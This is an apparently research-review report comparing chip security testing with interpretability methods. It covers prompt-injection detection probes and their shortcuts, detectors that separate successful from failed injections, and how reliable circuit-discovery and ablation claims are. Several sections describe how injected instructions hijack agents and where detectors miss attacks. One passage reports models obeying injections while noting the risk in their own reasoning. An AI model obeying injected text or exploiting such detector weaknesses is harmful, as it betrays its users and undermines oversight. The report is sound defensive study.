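The card's section on prompt injection doesn't describe how Anthropic builds the probes or how often they raise false alarms, so readers can't tell from these figures what the probes respond to. On its engineering blog, Anthropic groups probes with system prompts and training as measures that shape what an agent tends to do, whereas a sandbox limits what the agent can reach.

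### Passing the test without the model

Kale and Vishwanath examined the standard evaluation of injection probes, in which the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore differ in more than the injection. If the attack sits in a file that the agent opens at its third step, most positives come from the third step, and a probe can score well by recognising how far the conversation has progressed.

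To measure this effect, they trained a classifier on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output

The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs combined. This classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it had seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. The standard probes, which use thousands of internal values, scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone scored 0.80 to 0.86, and adding the lengths raised the score because an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

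A probe can still use such a shortcut on new data if the new data contain it too. Dong and colleagues took the gap between a probe's scores on training and test data as a rough measure of its reliance on shortcuts, and found that the gap narrowed as they added training examples. Their test used new applications, attacks and system prompts, but the seven-number classifier also did well on new applications, so a narrow gap is weak evidence against shortcuts based on position and length. A probe trained on AgentDojo also scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence, though a length cue could carry over to those benchmarks too.

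### Clean twins and look-alikes

A better comparison changes only the injection. Kale and Vishwanath built one from about 23,000 runs on each of six open models. They paired each attack with the same moment of the same task in a run without an injection, which they call the clean twin. When they replayed part of the data to check the match, 85–89% of pairs were identical token for token apart from the injected text.

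The test also included harmless look-alikes of the attacks. Each attack arrives in a formatted block that is addressed to the agent and appears to be signed by the user. A look-alike keeps the block but replaces the attacker's request with an ordinary notice, such as a change to a meeting time. Another case was the attacker's request in plain text, and a final one was a harmless instruction to a human reader.

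Kale and Vishwanath then trained a new probe whose negative examples included clean twins and look-alikes, which they call matched negatives. They also added the other moments of the clean runs and some plain-text attacks to the training data. The table shows the median percentage of each case that the probes flagged at a probability threshold of 0.5.

| Case | Right response | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched probe, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched probe, new applications |
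|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that fooled the agent | flag | 100 | 99 | 100 | 88 |
| Attacker's request in plain text | flag | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Clean twin | ignore | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | ignore | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | ignore | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |

The standard probe flags four in five conversations that contain no injection. It has still learned something about injections, since it ranks attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87. Both results can hold because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If every attack scored 0.9 and every clean twin scored 0.8, the AUROC would be 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every conversation.

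The two kinds of matched example fix different shortcuts. In applications seen in training, adding only clean twins to the standard data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other positions cut the rate on twins only to 45%, so the matching helps more than the extra clean data.

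The repair is also partly specific to the format it was trained on. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of the notices in seen applications. Its training data had included those formats only in attacks, and it had apparently learned to associate the formats themselves with attacks.

### New applications and the choice of threshold

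In new applications, the matched probe raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, and the results varied widely between models. One way to compare the probes fairly is to set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins. At that setting, the matched probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 30% for the other probe, and 96% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 78%. Both probes caught 91% on gpt-oss-20b, and the matched probe did worse by four or five percentage points on two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, each probe caught less than a third of attacks.

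An operator can't set a threshold from labelled attacks it hasn't seen yet. Kale and Vishwanath therefore also set thresholds from normal traffic, so that the probe flags 1% of harmless tool outputs from either the training applications or the application under test. The next table assumes that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. "Stopped" is the median share of successful attacks that the probe flags, and "checks" is the number of second checks per million tool outputs.

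| Threshold | Probe | Stopped, seen | Checks, seen | Stopped, new | Checks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.5 | standard | 100% | 315,000 | 100% | 290,000 |
| Probability of 0.5 | matched | 99% | 74,000 | 88% | 41,000 |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | standard | 79% | 20,000 | 80% | 60,000 |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | matched | 95% | 21,000 | 82% | 37,000 |
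| 1% of the application's own traffic | standard | 86% | 18,000 | 87% | 23,000 |
| 1% of the application's own traffic | matched | 94% | 31,000 | 74% | 21,000 |

At the default threshold, matched training reduces the time spent on second checks from about 88 hours to 21 in applications the probe had already seen. The advantage is much smaller at stricter thresholds because most clean twins score too low to cross them. In a new application, with the threshold set on that application's traffic, the standard probe works better. It stops 87% of successful attacks, compared with 74% for the matched probe, with similar time spent on second checks.

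Some of the improvement in the fourth row comes from the different procedure Kale and Vishwanath used to train their probe, not from matched examples. On the standard data, that procedure alone raised the share of attacks stopped from 79% to 91%. The matched examples added the last four points, but their main benefit is fewer false alarms.

It is also unclear how much the hidden states add. A simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output, trained on the same matched data, separated attacks from their twins about as well as the probe did. It flagged 4% of look-alikes in applications it had trained on. In new applications, it stopped 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the application's own traffic, but only 38% with one set on the training applications. It also missed more plain-text attacks. AgentDojo uses the same attacker accounts throughout each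 application, so both the filter and the probe may have partly learned to recognise account numbers.

For four of the six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the matched probe missed in new applications. On one Nemotron model, 1% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 25% of those the probe caught. The probe's scores were related to whether an injection worked, even though the labels recorded only whether one was present.

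### Five detectors and two outcomes

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security vendor Operant AI tested this relation on five methods. They gave 2,000 attacks to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and used a third language model to judge whether each response carried out the attacker's request. By this measure, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They compared the successful attacks with 1,000 harmless inputs, and separately compared the failed attacks with the same inputs.

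| Method | What it reads | How the researchers fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | residual stream at the last prompt token | clean inputs against injected ones |
| J-Lens | words the model appears ready to produce, such as "fraud" or "injection" | clean inputs against injected ones |
| Attention Tracker | how selected heads divide attention between the task and the outside text | 30 normal sentences and 30 simple attacks, to select the heads |
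| Role probe | how closely the outside text resembles a system message inside the model | identical documents presented in different message roles |
| Exposure probe | residual stream just before the reply | AgentDojo moments with and without an injection |

Attention Tracker doesn't classify the hidden state at all. At the last position in the prompt, it calculates for each selected head:

focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(outside text))

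A is the head's attention to each part. The detector's score is 1 minus the average focus. If a head's attention is 0.3 on the user's task and 0.1 on a document, its focus is 0.75 and it contributes a score of 0.25. If an injection reverses the two numbers, its contribution rises to 0.75.

J-Lens (Jacobian lens) translates a model's intermediate activations into the words the model would use for them. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently attack-related words appear in its output. The classifier takes some of its readings from the first 20 tokens of the response, so unlike the other four methods, it can't block a response before it begins.

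The role probe draws on Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion. They present the same text as a system message, a user message or a tool output, and train a probe to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the words are identical, the probe has to rely on how the model represents the role. If text from a web page then scores highly as a system message, the model is treating it, at least in this respect, as more authoritative than it is.

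| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, Attention Tracker has an AUROC of 0.794 and PIShield 0.793. A benchmark that reported only these figures would not show that one is much better at detecting the attacks that work and the other at detecting those that fail.

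Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong signal but is also easy for the model to recognise and reject. Methods that track how outside text enters the response would then give stronger signals for successful attacks. This explanation fits Attention Tracker well, since a model has to draw on the attacker's text to obey it. It fits the exposure probe less well. Both that probe and PIShield learned to detect the presence of an injection from the residual stream near the end of the prompt, yet one responds more to successful attacks and the other to failed ones. This difference must come from something else, perhaps the layer or the training data.

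The attacks may also explain part of the pattern. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that add a sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. A detector that responds to the added sentence would look better at detecting success on Gemma. The effect is probably small on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source and attack type could all contribute. The harmless inputs share the attacks' template but are different documents, so this comparison is less controlled than one between each attack and the same document without the injection.

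Ye and colleagues provide separate evidence that how a model perceives roles is related to its behaviour. Gupta and Tembey report that Ye and colleagues sampled 1,000 attacks on agents and sorted them by how strongly the injected text registered as a user message. Attack success rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. In 626 attempts with text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose from 9% to 90% as the resemblance increased. These results are still correlations, but unlike a test for the presence of an injected instruction, they include whether the attack succeeded.

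### Registering an injection and acting on it anyway

A model can obey an injected instruction despite having a clear internal sign of the injection. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had detected it. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its written reasoning but did not act defensively. In another 30.9%, it did not mention the risk.

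Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, but "knowledge" may be too strong a word, because a probe could read a signal even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. They found nearly as strong a signal in versions of two models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The signal may reflect the form of the text more than any judgement about its danger.

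To find out what the probes were tracking, Dong and colleagues wrote 128 descriptions, such as "prompt-injection risk is present". They asked each model to choose between each description and its opposite, then checked how well its answers matched the probe's scores. The plain description of an injection risk never ranked higher than 3rd and ranked as low as 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A probe that tracks directives would also respond to harmless ones, and Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe for the same model flagged 84% of harmless instructions in seen applications.

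Dong and colleagues also used the probe as part of a defence, inserting a short reminder about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detects an injection. On Qwen3-8B this reduced attack success from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the reminder at every turn, without any probe, reduced it to 3.6%, so the reduction comes mainly from the reminder. The probe helped by limiting the reminder's harm to normal tasks. The model completed 69.1% of them with the probe, compared with 54.3% when the reminder appeared at every turn.

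### Separate labels for presence and breach

Researchers can train separate probes to detect whether an injected instruction is present and whether it succeeds. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained both, using the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker but taking it from every head in the model and learning the weights in training. One probe learned to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The other was trained only on attacks and learned to separate those that had changed the model's output, which the paper calls breaches, from those that had not.

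The presence probe scored 1.000 on all six models in the study. When the same probe was used to predict which attacks would succeed, it scored only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. The two probes also relied largely on different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads and the breach probe used 100 to 300.

Attention Tracker also detected injections perfectly in these tests, although it scored only 0.794 and 0.707 overall on Gupta and Tembey's attacks. The method is much the same in both studies, so its accuracy evidently depends heavily on the inputs. Qin and colleagues used tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, with clean data as the negative examples. A detector can recognize that an instruction has been added to such data without being able to tell a malicious instruction from a harmless one.

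Predicting breaches is useful because many injections fail. If the model would have ignored an injection in a document, refusing to summarise the document protects nobody and deprives the user of the summary. Qin and colleagues therefore reject an input only if the first probe detects an injection and the second predicts a breach. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B and the baseline version of six prompt templates, 322 of 500 attacks failed. Attention Tracker and the presence probe would have rejected all 322. The combined system rejected 12.4% of them, and the successful attacks it let through made up 1.6% of the 500. An attacker who optimises text against a known detector can make some of these methods less reliable.

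The benefit comes more from training on the breach label than from using two probes. A single probe trained on all the inputs to predict breaches scored 0.949, almost as high as the specialised probe.

Part of that accuracy may reflect the prompt template. For sentiment classification on Qwen3-8B, the six templates had 178, 265, 43, 50, 0 and 0 breaches per 500 attacks. A predictor that used only the template would rank these 3,000 cases with an AUROC of about 0.85. The breach probe averaged 0.982 on this task across the six models. If that figure pools the templates, the probe has learned more than which templates are strong, but the relevant baseline is about 0.85, not 0.5.

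## How far circuit findings depend on the analyst's choices

Circuit discovery searches a whole network for the components and connections that carry out a behaviour, whereas most of the patching and probing studies examine one layer, position or direction at a time. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. They estimate how much the behaviour would change if an edge carried the wrong information, then keep the edges with the largest effects. Patching every edge separately takes many runs, so most methods approximate these effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.

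The analyst has to decide what counts as wrong information, how to measure the behaviour, and how many edges to keep. Published studies differ in these choices, and competent analysts could defend many combinations.

### Seven choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much these choices matter for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small that Kadu and colleagues also studied. In this task, the model supplies the missing name in sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". The model's graph has 32,491 edges. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation.

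A program turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then counted how often two circuits led to different statements. If n_c of the N circuits lead to statement c, the disagreement rate is:

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

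For example, if six of ten circuits point to early layers and four to late layers, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 53%. (Mahale calls this the flip rate, which has a different meaning in the patching studies.)

One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and 73.2% of all pairs disagreed. The table shows how much the disagreement rate falls when every analyst makes the same choice on one point.

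| Choice | Options | Disagreement if all analysts agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed edge's signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to score the edges | 7 (6 worked) | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

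The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is distributed over early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in a sparse circuit in late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Neither statement reaches 80%, the lowest threshold in the study.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, so Mahale also removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. Defensible analyses of the same model still credited different layers with the behaviour in 27% of pairs. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38%, so circuit discovery does find some information about location.

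The 27% is an average over very different cases. Circuits of 10,000 edges, almost a third of the graph, all led to the same statement, while the full statement differed in 45% of pairs of 10-edge circuits. But the smallest circuits chose the right name only about 51% of the time, little better than guessing, so some of the disagreement is between circuits that few researchers would publish.

### Why random circuits looked more stable

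Before Mahale controlled for size, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones, in 73.2% of pairs compared with 67.7%. Controlling for size reversed this result, and the rates at individual sizes explain why.

| Edges in circuit | Number of circuits | Discovered circuits disagree | Random circuits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
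| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the model, so every such set leads to the same statement. About 45% of the circuits are at least that large, so about a fifth of all random pairs agree for this reason alone, and their agreement contains no information about the model. Discovered circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 edges are concentrated in fewer heads and MLPs, so they can still disagree. Mahale therefore treats the direction of the pooled comparison as an artefact.

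The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second model but has not yet done so.

### Several circuits for one task

In the median pair of Mahale's circuits, 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. This may be partly because many different circuits can do the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives on the same task and model. They found one circuit, then searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all edges outside it set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

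A circuit with a perfect score may therefore not be the model's only mechanism for a task, and it may not work independently inside the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal values, A and B, and outputs 1 if either equals 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't settle which to choose. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes them, because the network then outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The researcher knows which intervention to try in this example, but usually doesn't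 in a large network.

The choice of prompts can change which circuit an analyst finds, even when the analyst isn't looking for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The effect of the same edge varied widely between prompts, so an average over a limited sample is uncertain. Using a cut-off to select edges can then turn small differences in these averages into very different circuits. They recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

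### Removing an attention head

Circuit claims also rely on simpler experiments in which a researcher removes one attention head and measures the damage. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code for GPT-2 small that did not remove the intended head. Each head in a layer produces a list of numbers. The layer joins these lists and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes the heads together, then adds the output to the residual stream. To remove a head, the researcher must set its numbers to zero before this mixing, but the code set a block of the same length to zero afterwards.

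Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and the mixing step produces their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the mixing gives 1 and −1. Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives 0 and 2, which still includes some of the first head's output and loses some of the second's.

Huang applied both versions to all 144 heads on a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The heads' effects under the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same happened on a smaller model, DistilGPT2. One version is a mistake, but it is an easy one to make, and it produced a ranking of heads that a reader could have accepted as correct. Because one version is wrong, the comparison does not measure disagreement between sound methods.

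Huang sets three conditions for a causal claim about a head. The researcher must first verify that the intervention removes what it is meant to remove.

The second condition is that the measure must be continuous and have room to change. GPT-2 small got every question wrong on an arithmetic task, so removing an attention head could not lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and removing a head could greatly reduce the probability it gave to the right word without changing any answers. Huang therefore measured the log of that probability.

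Finally, removing the selected heads must hurt performance more than removing matched controls, on examples that weren't used to select them. Huang chose the top five heads using 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had an effect as large as that of the selected heads.

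Even this did not show that the heads are specialised for copying. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, the difference was clearly larger than for random heads. Calling the GPT-2 heads "copying heads" would repeat the mistake of naming a transistor after the one game that fails without it. Setting a head to zero also puts the network in a state it never encounters in normal use, and Huang did not test replacements that disturb the network less.

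### Networks with random weights

A method can also find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. Chip evaluators face the same problem when they test thousands of readings per trace.

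*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a direct check for neural networks. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, keeps the architecture, and repeats the whole analysis on B such networks. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe.

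| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | no layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | only the middle layers significantly better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia-160m | significantly better by the final layers |

On film reviews, the probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model. The comparison with random networks discounts any success that does not depend on training. A review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to pick this up. The trained layers may still contain information about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training put it there. Kale and Vishwanath's word-count filter served a similar purpose for injection probes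 by showing how much a detector can learn from the text alone.

The paper calls this correction "a low bar" because it rules out only one alternative, that an untrained network would give the same result. A probe can pass and still read information the model never uses. In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A could also pass, even though one containing only B fits equally well. The paper therefore also asks researchers to report every explanation their evidence cannot exclude.

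### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they mainly varied the input instead of the method. They used a longer version of the copying task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. There were five input conditions: words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

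In the largest model, circuits for different bands overlapped by an average of 37%, almost the same as the 38% overlap between repeated extractions from the same band. Differences in the words therefore accounted for little of the variation between circuits.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered by adding the edges found in only one condition's circuits to the edges common to all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, so they were not specialised for rare or common words. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller test on grammatical agreement gave similar results.

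As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In all six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

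In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. Mahale corrected for this on GPT-2 small and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The transfer tests are better evidence that the Pythia circuits are interchangeable.

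The two studies also differ in what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on one discovery method, ACDC, and nearly all the circuits it found recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A second method selected quite different edges, but its circuits again had no consistent advantage on the words used to find them. Mahale varied many more parts of the method and kept circuits that performed little better than guessing. The results are compatible if new input samples mostly change which of several equivalent edges a method selects, while a change of method can also change which layers are identified as important. In Mahale's study, using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference to the disagreement rate.

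Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many evaluations can overstate a circuit's success because they keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the method did not select. For the connections common to all five conditions, this practice raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The circuits worked well when the other connections carried signals from a corrupted prompt, but those of the larger models almost stopped working when the researchers set the other connections to zero.

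Some procedures select nearly the same edges each time. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things had an average overlap of at least 86% across three runs with different data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97% across 40 runs on image classifiers. High overlap shows that a procedure is repeatable, but another procedure might consistently select different edges. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses that problem by running many configurations and sorting edges by how often they appear. Its results so far cover only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with short factual prompts.

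### Recurring parts and specific parts

Analysts may learn little about a particular task from a circuit, even if it recurs reliably. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They built circuits at two levels of detail. The coarse circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, of which each model has a few hundred to about 1,200. The fine circuits were made up of individual MLP neurons, of which each model has at least 229,000.

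For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then compared how much disabling this circuit damaged performance on the task with how much disabling the other tasks' circuits did. The table gives the results for two ways of scoring the units, EAP-IG and RelP.

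| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The coarse circuits are stable but barely specific. With EAP-IG, disabling the addition circuit hurts performance on a science test about as much as disabling the science test's own circuit. The neuron circuits are specific, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons that matter in any one example. In the one model tested, circuits built from learned features (directions in activation space that researchers hope correspond to single concepts) behaved much like the neuron circuits.

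The coarse circuits overlap largely because they share MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Disabling an entire block removes everything it does, so broad damage is not surprising. There were exceptions. Disabling the heads and MLP blocks found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Disabling the neuron circuit for the name task did not affect that task at all.

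The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. At the coarse level, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. An analyst comparing circuits for different tasks from two studies that used different scoring methods could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between the tasks.

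None of these studies examined prompt injection, but Li and Subramani's result is relevant to any claim to have found the heads or layers that make a model obey an injected instruction. If analysts find the same components across many attacks, those components may be the ones the model needs to follow any instruction, including its user's.

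## What the chip methods and the transformer methods share, and where they differ

When a laboratory fails a chip, it can state which limit the chip exceeded and estimate the risk of a false alarm. Researchers who identify a layer or set of attention heads where a transformer starts to follow an injected instruction can compare the effect with controls, but they have no agreed limit for judging it.

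The table compares three chip methods with three transformer methods. The chip methods are TVLA, the ranking of an AES coprocessor's cells, and the simulated faults in OpenTitan. The transformer methods are the patching of Qwen3-4B, the injection probe trained on matched examples, and Mahale's grid of circuit analyses. The comparison is this report's own.

| | Leakage test | Cell ranking | Simulated faults | Activation patching | Injection probe | Circuit discovery |
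|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target property | power depends on the data | switching follows one secret value | wrong output without an alarm | model refuses instead of complying | injected text is present | model picks the right name |
| Unit located | moment in the trace | cell | gate or group of gates | layer, at one token | direction at one layer | set of connections |
| Observation or intervention | observation | observation, in simulation | intervention, in simulation | intervention | observation | intervention, mostly approximated |
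| Null | both groups have the same average | no correlation with the leakage model | no input leads to harm | other donors work as well | clean twins score as high | random circuits of equal size agree as often |
| Replication rule | same moment and sign in two data sets | none | none needed, as the search is exhaustive | split-half test of the directions | new tasks and applications | 15,840 combinations of choices |
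| Check on the localisation | specific tests of named values | subtract the flagged cells and attack again | repair the circuit and search again | replace each part of the layer separately | compare classifiers that never see the model | compare the layers that different analyses name |
| Known failure | misses leaks that leave the averages equal | list changes with the leakage model | loose specification produces false findings | random donor works as well on some attacks | flags harmless text in formats seen only in attacks | conclusion changes with the performance measure |

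### Practices that both fields use

The clearest overlap is the use of matched inputs. SPARC compares runs that differ only in the key, and Kale and Vishwanath compare an attack with its clean twin. They also checked the matching with a classifier based on position and length. It scored at least 0.91 in the standard evaluation, but only 0.65–0.75 against clean twins and 0.59–0.65 against harmless look-alikes. Text length was the main remaining clue for telling attacks from their twins.

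Random controls in transformer work also have a counterpart in power analysis, where the wrong key guesses show how high a peak can get without the right key. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which examines how models apply a rule illustrated in the prompt, uses two controls for patching attention heads. One takes the donor activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The result counts as evidence for the circuit only if the matched donor restores the behaviour better than both controls.

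A device fails TVLA only if the leak recurs in a second data set. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check on the few directions that accounted for most of their patching effect. They split the runs in which the model resisted into two halves and derived directions from each half, and the two sets of directions had similar effects. Yu and colleagues learned their direction from three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until they had tested every family. Their test was stricter because a new family of attacks may not share topics and phrasing with the others, as two random halves of one data set do. TVLA's second data set is more like a random half, since it comes from the same device and the same fixed plaintext.

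Some interpretability researchers also correct for multiple tests. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested 81 internal directions for a link to an earlier part of the network and found a link for 68 of them. They limited the expected share of false findings to 5%, so about three of the 68 could be wrong. That limit would be too loose for certifying a chip, but a few errors do less harm in a list of 68 directions.

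TVLA specifies its inputs and its pass/fail threshold before testing begins. Mahale also fixed the decision thresholds before the main analysis, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome so that neither could be presented afterwards as a surprise.

### What the transformer studies lack

TVLA's limit of 4.5 corresponds to a known false-alarm probability at each reading. Wen and colleagues instead use a relative threshold, counting a layer as effective if its flip rate is at least 75% of the highest rate in the sweep. Under this rule, every model has effective layers, however weak the effect. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the highest rate was 21%, so a layer with a flip rate of 16% would count as effective. Mahale's criterion for filing a statement is absolute, but it has been proposed in one paper and isn't an agreed threshold.

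The studies also rarely report how large an effect they could have missed. Wen and colleagues found that patching agents from a resistant donor worked no better than patching them from a random one, but they had only 36 hijacked runs on one benchmark and 10 on the other. Suppose the resistant donor stopped the attack in 50% of runs and the random donor in 20%. If the runs for the two donors were independent, a standard comparison at the 5% level would detect this difference about three quarters of the time with 36 runs per donor, but less than 30% of the time with 10. The negative result on the benchmark with 10 runs is therefore weak evidence that single-token patching fails in agents.

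Chip evaluation had the same gap, as Whitnall and Oswald found no discussion of statistical power in the original TVLA specification. Their advice, which does not depend on the physics of chips, is that evaluators should report and justify both error rates, and state the smallest effect the test can detect and what the test does not cover.

The institutions around chip testing are harder to copy. Azouaoui and colleagues note that both main certification schemes require an accredited laboratory to test the product and a government agency to oversee the process. Interpretability researchers check one another's methods, as Kale and Vishwanath did with standard injection probes, but none of the transformer studies compared here went through anything like accreditation. Accreditation also doesn't remove all judgement. Azouaoui and colleagues say that the measurement setup depends on engineering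 skill that is hard to evaluate, and that no scheme can claim its setups are optimal.

### An exact key and a judged outcome

In a chip test, the key and the input determine every intermediate value. Goodwill and colleagues also require the laboratory to check that each output matches what the algorithm should produce.

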